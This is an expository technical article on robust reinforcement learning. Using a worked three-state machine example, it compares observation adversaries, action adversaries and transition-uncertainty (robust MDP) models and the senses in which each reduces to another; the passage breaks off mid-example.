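# Observation adversaries, action adversaries and transition uncertainty in reinforcement learning: when one reduces to another

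## Three places where an adversary can act on a decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from numerical rewards how to act over many steps. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. Most training takes place in a simulator or under other controlled conditions, and the conditions in which people later use the policy tend to differ. A sensor may give the wrong position for the agent. A motor may deliver a different force from the one the policy chose. The floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, so the same action has a different effect.

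Robust reinforcement learning looks for policies that still earn good rewards under such disturbances. It usually assumes an adversary, real or imagined, who picks the disturbance within a permitted range that reduces the agent's reward the most. A policy earns at least as much under any other disturbance in the range as it does against this adversary, whether the disturbance comes from an attacker or a worn part.

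An adversary can act on what the agent observes, as a faulty sensor does, on the action that reaches the environment, as a faulty motor does, or on how the environment responds, as a slippery floor does. Researchers have given each case its own formal model, and they disagree about how far these models describe the same problem. The disagreement matters to engineers who train a policy against bad sensors and want to know whether this also gives some protection against slippery floors.

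### A decision process without an adversary

All three models start from the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The kernel's row at (s,a) is the probability distribution over next states for that state and action. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

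A machine with three states can show how the parts of a decision process fit together. It has two running modes, x and y, and a failed state F, from which it never recovers. It earns 1 per step in either running mode and 0 per step in F. The operator has two buttons, a and b. Button a is safe in mode x and button b is safe in mode y, and pressing the wrong button leads to F. After a safe press, the machine goes to x or y with probability 1/2 each.

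| State and action | Reward | Next state x | Next state y | Next state F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x, b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y, b | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| F, a or b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V_π(s) of a policy π at a state s is the expected discounted sum when the process starts in s and the agent follows π. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, mentions another interpretation of γ, in which rewards count in full but the process stops with probability 1−γ after each step. With γ = 0.9, the value used for the machine, the process would last ten steps on average.

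The Bellman equation makes it possible to compute a value without summing an infinite stream. It expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_π(s') ]

Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. There is one such equation per state, and for a fixed policy the equations are linear, so one can solve them by hand when there are few states.

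The first policy, "matching", presses a in x and b in y. Both modes then give a reward of 1 and lead to x or y with equal probability, so they have the same value V, which satisfies the Bellman equation V = 1 + 0.9V. This gives V = 10, which agrees with the other reading of γ, where the machine earns 1 on each of ten steps on average.

Now take the policy that always presses a. The failed condition has value 0. In y the operator collects 1 and breaks the machine, so V(y) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. In x the press is safe, and

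V(x) = 1 + 0.9 (½ V(x) + ½ × 1) = 1.45 + 0.45 V(x),

which gives V(x) = 1.45/0.55 = 2.636. The same method gives the values of the other policies worth knowing.

| Policy | Value at x | Value at y |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (a in x, b in y) | 10 | 10 |
| Always a | 2.636 | 1 |
| Always b | 1 | 2.636 |
| Mismatching (b in x, a in y) | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin between a and b | 1.818 | 1.818 |

The matching policy is the best one, since a running machine cannot earn more than 1 per step. We can also confirm this by replacing the policy's average in the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions. At x, action a yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and action b yields 1, so switching does not help, and the same holds at y. Grand-Clément proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. With an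 adversary, such a policy does not always exist.

Fixing a policy π turns the decision process into a Markov chain that moves from state s to state s' with probability Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a). These transition probabilities are called the induced dynamics. Under the matching policy, the machine moves between x and y at random forever. Under "always a", it does so only until it first reaches y, and then it fails. Because the reward in this process depends only on the state, the induced dynamics determine the value.

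### One time step, and where each adversary enters

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, split a time step into the moments at which something passes between agent and environment, and let an attacker intervene at each of them. With the next state as the last item, the order is this:

1. The process is in a true state s.
2. The agent receives an observation. Without an adversary this is s itself. An observation adversary substitutes a false state ν(s).
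3. The policy produces an action from the state that the agent received. An action adversary replaces or perturbs that action before it takes effect.
4. The next state follows the kernel's row at the true state and the action that took effect. In a robust MDP the adversary has picked the kernel.

McMahan and colleagues also consider an attacker who changes the reward and one who moves the process to a different true state. Reward attacks fall outside the question here because an agent uses the reward function only during training, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. Changes to the true state belong with changes to the transition kernel, as Schott and colleagues also classify them, because moving the process to another state after a transition alters the transition.

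*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the formal model of an observation adversary. The motivating example is a car that plans its route from GPS readings. If a reading is wrong, a sensible plan for the reported position can steer the car into a wall. In the model, each state s has a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show in its place, typically its neighbours within the range of measurement error. The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), the agent acts with probabilities π(a|ν(s)), and the environment transitions from the true state s. A policy's worst-case value is its value under the most damaging ν. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is a fixed function of the current state, and they restrict it to B(s) because the problem would be trivial if the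 adversary could show any state.

In a partially observable MDP, the standard model for agents with imperfect sensors, each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed probabilities cannot represent an adversary who looks for the worst-case observation.

For the machine, let B(x) and B(y) both equal {x, y}, so that the indicator can show either mode regardless of the true one. An operator who follows the matching policy in mode x, and whose indicator shows y, presses b and breaks a working machine. An operator who always presses a does the same thing whatever the indicator shows. Schott and colleagues make the general point that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change to the dynamics affects everything that comes after it.

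Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define two forms of action adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the environment executes the adversary's action with probability α and the agent's action otherwise. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), it executes (1−α)a + αb, a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b. They compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push and the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force. In both, α measures the adversary's strength, and α = 0 gives the ordinary MDP.

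A blend makes sense only for actions that can be averaged, such as motor torque. With α = 0.1, if the agent chooses a torque of 1 and the adversary chooses −1, the motor delivers 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The machine has only two buttons, so the PR-MDP fits it. With the same α, an operator who presses a in mode x breaks the machine with probability 0.1, because the adversary would always press b.

In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and its action goes through unchanged, but the transition probabilities are uncertain. The model replaces the single kernel with a set of kernels, called a transition uncertainty set, and judges each policy by its value under the worst kernel in that set. Such sets arise naturally when people estimate transition probabilities from limited data. The set can, for example, include every kernel whose entries lie within some margin of the estimates. *Robust Markov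 Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent known in the literature as "nature". In Grand-Clément's basic version, the agent commits to a policy and nature commits to a kernel, which stays the same for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues consider the model suited to changes in the environment itself, such as a robot's mass or length. For the machine, an uncertainty set might allow each safe press to fail, and send the machine to F, with any probability up to 0.1.

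### How freely nature may choose

An uncertainty set also determines which choices nature can combine, and two conditions describe the standard cases. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of sets, one for each state-action pair, so nature chooses the row for each pair independently. It is s-rectangular if it is a product of sets, one for each state, so nature's choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions of one state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

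In the machine example, suppose that a fails in mode x with probability p, that b fails in mode y with probability q, and that nature can pick p and q separately, each between 0 and 0.1. This set is (s,a)-rectangular. Now suppose that the wiring in mode x can be crossed, so that with probability p each button does the other's job. Then a breaks the machine with probability p, and b, which normally breaks it, is safe with probability p. Because p now governs two rows of the same state, the set is only s-rectangular. If the same crossing also affects mode y with the same p, nature can't choose the two states' transitions independently, and the set is not rectangular.

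Suilen and colleagues explain that, in the s-rectangular case, nature chooses without seeing the agent's last action. Authors often leave this convention unstated. In the crossed-wires example, nature would set p = 0.1 if it knew that the operator had pressed a, and p = 0 if it knew that the operator had pressed b, so the tie between the two rows would no longer constrain its choice. Suilen and colleagues show that the convention can change both the value and the best policy.

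Rectangularity is popular because it lets nature minimise state by state, as the agent maximises, so a version of the Bellman equation still holds. Without it, the problem is in general much harder to solve.

### What a reduction has to preserve

An operator who always presses the correct button faces the same danger from an action adversary with α = 0.1 as from a kernel in which safe presses fail with probability 0.1. Such matches suggest a reduction, which rewrites one problem as another with the same value and lets a solution to the second be converted into a solution to the first. However, "reduces" has different meanings in different papers, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between them.

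The strictest sense of reduction requires the rewritten problem to give every policy the same worst-case value as the original. The two problems then rank all policies identically, so they have the same optimal policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study the corresponding question for learned models of an environment, without an adversary. They prove that a model that gives the right value for every policy yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment, and that the model only needs to be right about all deterministic policies. They also argue that leaving out even one deterministic policy is unsafe, since it might be the only optimal one.

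A model of the machine can be badly wrong about just one policy. In one such model, a safe press gives a reward of 2.636 once and then leads to F, while a wrong press still gives a reward of 1 and leads to F. The model's values are exactly right for "always a", "always b" and the mismatching policy, but it values the matching policy at 2.636 when the true value is 10.

The same model illustrates a weaker sense of reduction, which requires only that the best policy stay the same. In the faulty model, the matching policy is still the best choice from both running modes, so an operator who solved that model would press the right buttons but badly misjudge the resulting reward. This may be good enough for finding a policy, but it isn't enough to certify that performance will stay at or above some floor.

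The third sense settles for a bound. Write W(π) for the worst-case value of a policy in the original problem and W'(π) for its value in the rewritten one, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If π' is the best policy in the rewritten problem and π is the best in the original, then

W(π') ≥ W'(π') − ε ≥ W'(π) − ε ≥ W(π) − 2ε,

so carrying the solution back costs at most 2ε. Whether this is useful depends on the size of ε. Starting from x, the matching policy is worth 10 and its nearest deterministic rival 2.636, a gap of 7.364. An error of 3 in each value could not reverse their order, but an error of 4 could.

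The word "reduction" also tends to obscure the order in which the policy and the uncertainty set are chosen. In a robust MDP, the uncertainty set is fixed before anyone picks a policy. If we instead fix a policy first and then look for a set of kernels that reproduces what an adversary can do to it, the result may be a policy-dependent uncertainty set. Such a set can give each policy its correct value without turning the search for the best policy into a robust MDP.

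These distinctions lead to three views. The one-framework view, found in Schott and colleagues and, for attacks, in McMahan and colleagues, is that every adversary alters some component of a single process, and that for any fixed policy the attacker's problem is itself an ordinary MDP. The separation view is that corrupting observations is different in kind because it leaves the true state and the dynamics unchanged. Zhang and colleagues take this view when they distinguish their model from both robust MDPs and action attacks. The intermediate view is that the adversaries are equivalent up to a bound when the policy is smooth, meaning that its action probabilities change little between a state and any other state the observation adversary can show in its place.

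The first of these claims concerns the value of each fixed policy, while the separation view mostly concerns the search for the best one, so the two are more compatible than they sound. McMahan and colleagues support parts of both views. They describe attacks in a single framework, but they also show that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general once observation attacks are allowed, which means no one knows an efficient method that always works. They show that an efficient method does exist for defences based on the current state when observation attacks are excluded.

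## The case for one framework: with the policy fixed, every adversary selects a Markov chain

The case for one framework is strongest when the policy is fixed, as when a company has finished training a controller and wants to know only how badly it could perform under attack. Once the adversary's strategy is fixed too, the resulting Markov chain and the expected reward in each state determine the policy's value. Two adversaries that produce the same chain and the same expected rewards therefore do the same damage, wherever in the time step they act.

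For a policy π, the probability of moving from s to s' is as follows:

- An observation adversary ν gives Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) P(s'|s,a).
- An action adversary that replaces each action a in state s with μ(s,a) gives Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,μ(s,a)).
- Nature, having picked a kernel P̃ from the uncertainty set, gives Σ_a π(a|s) P̃(s'|s,a).

In the first two cases, the expected reward has the same form, with R in place of P. In a robust MDP, it normally remains Σ_a π(a|s) R(s,a).

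These sums go beyond the framework of Schott and colleagues, in which an attack on a state or an action alters the transition function, while a false observation alters a separate function that maps states to observations. Both kinds of attack alter the same transition probabilities only when the policy is fixed, because the probability of moving from s to s' then combines what the agent sees, what it does in response and how the environment reacts.

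### Merging the adversary with the policy

The first theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers the observation case. For a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary ν, the value satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation with π(a|ν(s)) in place of π(a|s). This holds because the policy and the adversary merge into a single policy, π_ν(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)), to which the standard MDP results apply.

Suppose the machine's indicator always shows the wrong mode, so ν(x) = y and ν(y) = x. An operator who follows the matching policy then presses b in x and a in y. This is the mismatching policy, which has value 1 from either mode, so the wrong readings reduce the value from 10 to 1.

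Because the attacked policy is itself a policy, formulas that compare two policies also measure the damage from an attack. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, use one based on the advantage of an action, which is the gain from taking it once and then following π rather than following π throughout. The loss from an attack is minus the average advantage of the attacked policy's actions, divided by 1−γ. The average is over the states that the attacked policy visits, with less weight on later steps. In the machine, pressing b in x has an advantage of 1 − 10 = −9. The attacked operator does this on the first step, which has a weight of 0.1, and then stays in F, where no action matters. The average is therefore −0.9, and the loss is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

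The damage depends on which measurement is wrong. Chen and colleagues took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error of 0.4 to one measurement at a time. Without errors, the policy earned an average reward of about 3,548 over 20 episodes. With the error in the torso's angle it earned 3,584, but with the same error in the torso's angular velocity it earned only 415.

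*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses the merged policy to design attacks. The attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" that earns as little as possible, then looks for false observations that make the victim imitate it. Against one agent playing the Atari game Pong, this attack lowered the average score from 20.6 to −21, the lowest possible, while random noise of the same size had no effect. The paper still describes the effects of altered observations and altered dynamics as structurally different, so researchers can use the merged policy without accepting that the two problems are the same.

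### A matching set of kernels

Merging puts the adversary's effect into the policy. Turning an observation adversary into a robust MDP requires putting that effect into the transition kernel instead and leaving the policy unchanged.

This is simplest for a deterministic policy. In state s, the adversary may show any state ŝ in B(s), and the agent responds with π(ŝ), so the next state has distribution P(·|s,π(ŝ)). The corresponding uncertainty set lets the row at (s,π(s)) be any of the distributions P(·|s,π(ŝ)) with ŝ in B(s) and leaves all other rows unchanged. Because ν picks the state to show separately for each true state, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. For the matching policy in the machine, the row at (x,a) can be either the usual one or the one that leads to F with certainty, and the same holds for the row at (y,b). Nature chooses failure in both modes, and the value is again 1.

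No further adjustment is needed here because the machine's reward depends only on the state. In general, the reward has to change with the row, so P(·|s,π(ŝ)) must be paired with R(s,π(ŝ)). Suppose button b uses electricity worth 0.5, so pressing it earns 0.5 instead of 1. With the swapped indicator, the operator earns 0.5 by pressing b in x and 1 by pressing a in y, and breaks the machine in both cases. If only the rows change, the calculation still uses the reward for the button the operator would have pressed with a correct indicator. It therefore swaps the two rewards, giving 1 in x and 0.5 in y. An exact match then needs an uncertainty set of pairs, each with a row and its reward.

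A policy that randomises has no single action π(s) whose row could change. One solution is to give every action in s the same row,

P̃(s'|s,a) = Σ_a' π(a'|ŝ) P(s'|s,a') for every a,

and the same reward, Σ_a' π(a'|ŝ) R(s,a'). It then makes no difference which action the agent draws in s, and the process behaves exactly as if the agent had seen ŝ.

Suppose an operator presses the right button for the displayed mode with probability 0.9. If the indicator is correct, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. If it shows the wrong mode, the matching kernel gives both buttons the same row, which leads to x and y with probability 0.05 each and to F with probability 0.9. The value then falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.10.

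This set is s-rectangular because one choice of ŝ determines all the rows of a state. Choosing ŝ separately for each action would not make the worst case any worse, because every action's row comes from the same list and the same entry is worst for all of them. Both constructions use π to define the set, so it is policy-dependent.

The rewriting also works in only one direction. The policy "always a" has value 2.636 at x whatever state is displayed. A kernel in which safe presses fail with probability 0.1 lowers that value to 2.361, which no observation adversary can do. A related difference appears in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021), a formal verification paper that combines the policy and the MDP into one Markov chain and studies how far an attacker can lower the probability of a desired property, such as never reaching a failed state.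 An attacker who alters the kernel can change the chain's probabilities continuously, whereas one who alters the policy makes them jump from one set of values to another.

### A matching action adversary

An action adversary can also reproduce the effect of a false observation, and the reward needs no adjustment because it depends on the action that takes effect. Suppose the policy π is deterministic and the adversary can replace π(s) with π(ŝ) for any ŝ in B(s). McMahan and colleagues write out the two attacks for such policies. Showing the agent a false state s† gives the next-state probabilities P(s'|s,π(s†)), and substituting an action a† gives P(s'|s,a†). When a† = π(s†), the transitions and rewards are identical. In the machine, the adversary replaces a with b in x and b with a in y, and the matching policy again has value 1.

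| Adversary against the matching policy | What it does | Next state from x or y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | x or y, each with probability 1/2 | 10 |
| Observation | Shows y in x and x in y | F | 1 |
| Action | Replaces a with b in x and b with a in y | F | 1 |
| Kernel | Makes a fail in x and b fail in y | F | 1 |

When the policy is stochastic, the result depends on whether the adversary acts before or after the agent draws its action. A false observation ŝ changes the action probabilities, but the adversary cannot control which action is drawn. An exactly equivalent action adversary would have to replace the distribution π(·|s) with π(·|ŝ) before the draw. The action attacker of McMahan and colleagues is more powerful because it sees the sampled action before choosing a replacement.

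The difference can be large. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin to choose a button, and the adversary can cross the wires in either mode. If the adversary has to decide before the toss, crossing the wires has no effect, since each button is still equally likely to be the right one. The value stays at 1.818, as it does under a false display. An adversary who decides after seeing the result crosses the wires only when the operator has picked the right button, so the machine always fails on the first step and the value is 1.

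An adversary that sees the agent's sampled action is at least as strong as the observation adversary if it may randomise and may use any action that the policy could take at some ŝ in B(s). It can ignore the agent's action and sample its own from π(·|ŝ).

### Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy

The second theorem of Zhang and colleagues deals with an adversary who looks for the most damaging ν. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

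V(s) = min_{ŝ in B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [ R(s,a,s') + γ V(s') ].

The right-hand side takes one table of values and returns another. By the theorem, this operation is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the operation from any starting guess therefore converges to the worst-case value.

For the matching policy, a guess of 10 in both modes becomes 1 after one round, because the adversary can choose between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 1. The value then stays at 1. For "always a", the display makes no difference and convergence takes longer. Starting from 0, the value at x goes through 1, 1.9, 2.305 and 2.487 as it converges to 2.636.

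The proof treats the adversary as an agent with its own MDP. This MDP has the same states as the original problem, the adversary's action in s is the false state ŝ it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Sun and Zheng (2024) write this MDP compactly in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, with next-state probabilities Σ_a π(a|ŝ) P(s'|s,a) and reward −Σ_a π(a|ŝ) R(s,a). In Zhang and colleagues' version, the reward can also depend on the next state, so they average over the actions that could have led from s to s', weighting each by its probability. They also penalize showing any state outside B(s) heavily enough that an optimal adversary never does so.

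Because this construction makes the adversary's problem an ordinary finite MDP, there is a deterministic ν that is worst from every starting state.

Nature's problem has the same form when the uncertainty set is rectangular, and Grand-Clément models the evaluation of a fixed policy as a "minimizing MDP". *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the construction for s-rectangular sets, in which nature's actions at s are the permitted rows. A stationary choice of rows is optimal, so nature gains nothing by reacting to the history. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes an earlier result by Iyengar that, against a stationary policy, an adversary who may change the rows at every visit does best by keeping them the same.

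### One construction for four kinds of attack

McMahan and colleagues extend the idea of an adversary with its own MDP to all four of their attacks, and call the result a meta-MDP. It divides each time step into four sub-steps. The attacker sees the state, observation, action and reward in turn, and may replace each one before the process continues.

A meta-state records what has happened so far within the current time step, so each decision depends only on the present meta-state, as the Markov assumption requires. The attacker has its own reward function, which can be the negative of the victim's reward or can equal 1 whenever the victim takes the attacker's target action.

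The attacker collects its reward only in the fourth sub-step, so the discount factor has to change. McMahan and colleagues set it to γ^(1/4), which gives a total discount of γ over four sub-steps. With γ = 0.9, the discount per sub-step is about 0.974. If sub-steps are counted from zero, every reward is also multiplied by γ^(3/4), but this factor is the same for every attack and does not affect which one is best.

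An attacker limited to one kind of attack is a special case. For example, we rule out action attacks by allowing the attacker only one choice in the third sub-step, the action the agent took. If the attacker can change only the observation, then against the matching policy it passes on the true state x, replaces the observation x with y, and leaves the resulting press of b and the reward of 1 unchanged. The machine then fails. Ignoring the constant factor, the attacker's discounted total is −1, compared with −10 without an attack.

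An attacker can also compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, provided that there are finitely many reward values or that reward attacks are impossible. The number of meta-states grows with the product of the numbers of states, observations, actions and reward values, so it is polynomial in the size of the original problem. The machine has three states, three possible observations, two actions and two reward values, which gives 3 + 9 + 18 + 36 = 66 meta-states. The construction still works if the victim's policy uses a finite memory, which then becomes part of the meta-state.

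The four sub-steps have a second advantage over the compact form of Zhang and colleagues. The compact form multiplies the policy's probabilities by the kernel's in a single transition, while each sub-step of the meta-MDP involves only one distribution. McMahan and colleagues prove that if the environment and the policy are both linear, meaning that their probabilities are inner products of feature vectors, the meta-MDP is also linear, with a dimension at most one higher than the larger of their dimensions. Standard methods for large linear problems can then find the attack.

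Attacks that fit the same framework can do different amounts of damage. McMahan and colleagues tested several on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The agent's optimal policy earned 3 without an attack. The attacker could act only in two regions at the edges of the grid. Its best attack on observations reduced the agent's total to −100, and its best attack on actions reduced it to −160. Moving the agent to a different cell reduced it only to 0, because the agent could walk out of the lava immediately. The action attack may have done more damage partly because a false observation can trigger only actions that the policy takes somewhere, while an action attacker doesn't have this limit.

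### State perturbation as a special case of transition perturbation

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) call state perturbation "a special case of transition perturbation", which looks like a broader claim. They are a different group from the one that introduced the SA-MDP. Their paper is about training robots to cope with uncertain physical parameters such as friction, and an appendix explains how the method could also handle perturbed states.

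The argument starts from a model in which the next state is f(s,a) + η, a prediction plus random noise. A perturbation adds a shift β of length at most 1, so the next state becomes f(s,a) + η + β. One can treat β as another parameter of the dynamics model, like friction or mass, whose permitted values form an uncertainty set.

No policy appears in this derivation, so every policy faces the same set of kernels. This makes the result a reduction in the strictest sense, and it still holds when the policy is optimized. However, it concerns a shift in the state that the process actually enters. The agent acts on f(s,a) + η + β, and the next transition also starts there. Under an observation adversary, the agent would act on the shifted state, but the next transition would start from the unshifted one. The appendix therefore covers what McMahan and colleagues call a state attack and proves nothing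 about false observations.

To cover false observations, one would have to fix a deterministic policy π and choose the shift β = f(s,π(ŝ)) − f(s,π(s)). This shift moves the predicted next state to the one the agent would reach by acting on the false observation ŝ. The range of shifts would then depend on the policy, and if the reward depends on the action, it would have to change too.

The machine shows how much the two kinds of perturbation can differ. Let one adversary switch the machine between x and y after any safe press, with a correct indicator, and let another leave the machine alone but control the indicator. The worst-case values, starting from x, are these:

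| Policy | No adversary | Adversary switches the mode | Adversary controls the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Always a | 2.636 | 1.9 | 2.636 |

The matching policy reads the new mode correctly after every switch and presses the right button. Against the policy "always a", the same adversary sends the machine to y after the first press, and the second press breaks it.

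## Action adversaries as robust MDPs: the reductions that are exact

One set of transition kernels reproduces an action adversary for every policy, so we can solve the corresponding robust MDP and use the resulting policy against the original adversary. The reduction is exact only if the rewards change together with the transitions. The kind of robust MDP depends on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing its own. By contrast, the set of kernels that reproduces an observation adversary changes with the policy, so it helps to evaluate a policy but not to search for the best one.

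### Mixing policies and mixing kernels

In a PR-MDP, the agent follows a policy π, the adversary follows a policy β, and the adversary's action takes effect with probability α. Action a therefore takes effect in state s with probability (1−α)π(a|s) + αβ(a|s). The probability of moving from s to s' is

Σ_a [(1−α)π(a|s) + αβ(a|s)] P(s'|s,a) = (1−α) Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) + α q(s'|s),

where q(s'|s) = Σ_b β(b|s) P(s'|s,b) is the distribution of the next state when the adversary alone is in control. It does not depend on π. Now define a new kernel in which nobody interferes with the agent:

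P̃(s'|s,a) = (1−α) P(s'|s,a) + α q(s'|s).

An agent that follows π under P̃ moves between states with exactly the same probabilities as before, because the term αq is the same for every action and the action probabilities sum to 1, so averaging over actions leaves it unchanged. The same argument applies to the reward, which becomes R̃(s,a) = (1−α)R(s,a) + α Σ_b β(b|s) R(s,b).

Each adversary policy β thus defines one model (P̃, R̃), which does not depend on the agent's policy. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the PR-MDP is a special case of the robust MDP. They state the result for the optimal policy, but by their argument every policy has the same worst-case value in both problems, so this is a reduction in the strictest sense.

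For the machine with α = 0.1, the adversary's button in mode x affects that mode's two rows as follows. Each entry lists the probabilities of x, y and F.

| Adversary's button in mode x | Row for a | Row for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| b | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The adversary presses b in x and a in y to make the machine fail. The matching policy then survives each step with probability 0.9, and its value solves V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, which gives 5.263 instead of 10.

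### Why a deterministic policy is enough

Write Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') for the worth of taking action a in state s and collecting the value V afterwards. The best worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = max_π min_β [(1−α) Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α Σ_b β(b|s) Q(s,b)]
= (1−α) max_a Q(s,a) + α min_b Q(s,b).

The first term contains only the agent's choice and the second only the adversary's, so each side can optimise its own term without knowing what the other does, and it makes no difference who commits first. Randomising doesn't help the agent, because an average of Q-values is never larger than the largest one. This is how Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

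In this equation, the agent picks the action with the highest Q in each state, as it would in an ordinary MDP, and α affects that choice only through the value V of the states that may follow. This can still change the best policy. Suppose the machine has a third button, c, which earns 1 and moves it from either running mode into a slow mode. In slow mode it earns 0.8 per step forever and no button can break it, so slow mode is worth 8 and pressing c is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Without an adversary, the operator should ignore c, since the matching policy earns 10. With α = 0.1, matching earns 5.263, while pressing c at the first opportunity earns 0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.48, so the operator does best by leaving the running modes, where a wrong press can break the machine.

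The split also makes the problem easier to solve. Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The agent finds its best policy against the current adversary, which is an ordinary MDP, and then the adversary switches to the action with the lowest Q in each state. Suppose the adversary starts by always pressing a. The agent's best response is the matching policy, worth 7.207 in x, where the adversary's button is harmless, and 6.586 in y. The adversary then switches to b in x, where b is the worse button for the agent. The value falls to 5.263, and a further round changes nothing. In general, each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ. In most two-player games, the second step would require solving a small game in every state, whereas here the adversary only has to find a minimum.

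### Seeing the agent's action gives the adversary nothing

The kernel P̃ uses the same distribution q(·|s) in the rows of all actions in state s, so the set of kernels is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. An adversary that can choose a different q for each action seems more dangerous, because it can react to the agent's action.

In a PR-MDP, this extra freedom doesn't help the adversary. When the adversary's action takes effect, the agent's action has no influence on what happens next, so the most damaging replacement is the action with the lowest Q-value, whatever the agent chose. Every policy therefore has the same worst-case value under the tied set and under the larger, (s,a)-rectangular one.

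For example, suppose the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between the buttons. If the adversary replaces the press with probability α = 0.1, the coin policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.45) = 1.681, whether or not the adversary sees the coin. If the adversary instead acts on the press by crossing the wires with probability up to 0.1, the policy's value stays at 1.818 when the adversary decides before the toss, but falls to 1.681 when it decides afterwards.

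Untying the rows is useful because the larger set contains kernels that the tied set leaves out. Suppose that on a worn machine, button b fails 5% of the time in mode y, while a still always breaks the machine there. No kernel in the tied set behaves this way, because with α = 0.1, b fails 5% of the time only if the adversary presses each button half the time, and then a would work 5% of the time. The untied set does contain this kernel, since the adversary can press each button half the time when the operator presses b and always press a when the operator presses a. The worst-case value of 5.263 is therefore also a lower bound on the matching policy's value on the worn machine.

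Grand-Clément proves that a robust MDP with a closed (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set always has a deterministic optimal policy, even if the set is not convex. When the rewards are fixed, this gives a second way to prove the result about PR-MDPs.

### Rewards and transitions have to change together

The two-sided reduction is simplest when the reward does not depend on the action. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves this case in full for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert instead of following a given reward. The learner knows only which states the expert visited in the real environment, and it has to train in a single simulator with somewhat different dynamics. It therefore needs a policy that works for a whole set of transition kernels around the simulator's. Training against an opponent that sometimes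 chooses the action in the learner's place avoids having to simulate those other kernels, because the opponent can act in the simulator the learner already has.

Their theorem covers costs that depend only on the current state and the next one. The proof compares the probabilities of whole sequences of states. One step at a time, it shows that the agent facing the opponent in the simulator and the agent alone under the corresponding kernel P̃ produce every sequence with the same probability. Any cost that depends only on the states then has the same expected total. (In their notation α is the agent's share of control, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 here.)

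They also require an α for which the set of kernels contains the real environment's kernel. They state this condition for the tied set, where it is demanding. The real kernel's rows for any two actions in the same state must differ by exactly the simulator's difference multiplied by the agent's share of control. The untied set relaxes this condition without lowering any policy's worst-case value.

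When rewards depend on the action, the replacement action in a PR-MDP determines both the reward and the next state. But when Tessler and colleagues write out the equivalent robust MDP, they let nature minimise separately over a set of kernels and a set of rewards. Nature can then combine one action's reward with another action's transition, which no adversary in the PR-MDP can do.

A process with one live state shows the difference. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and let the agent have three actions:

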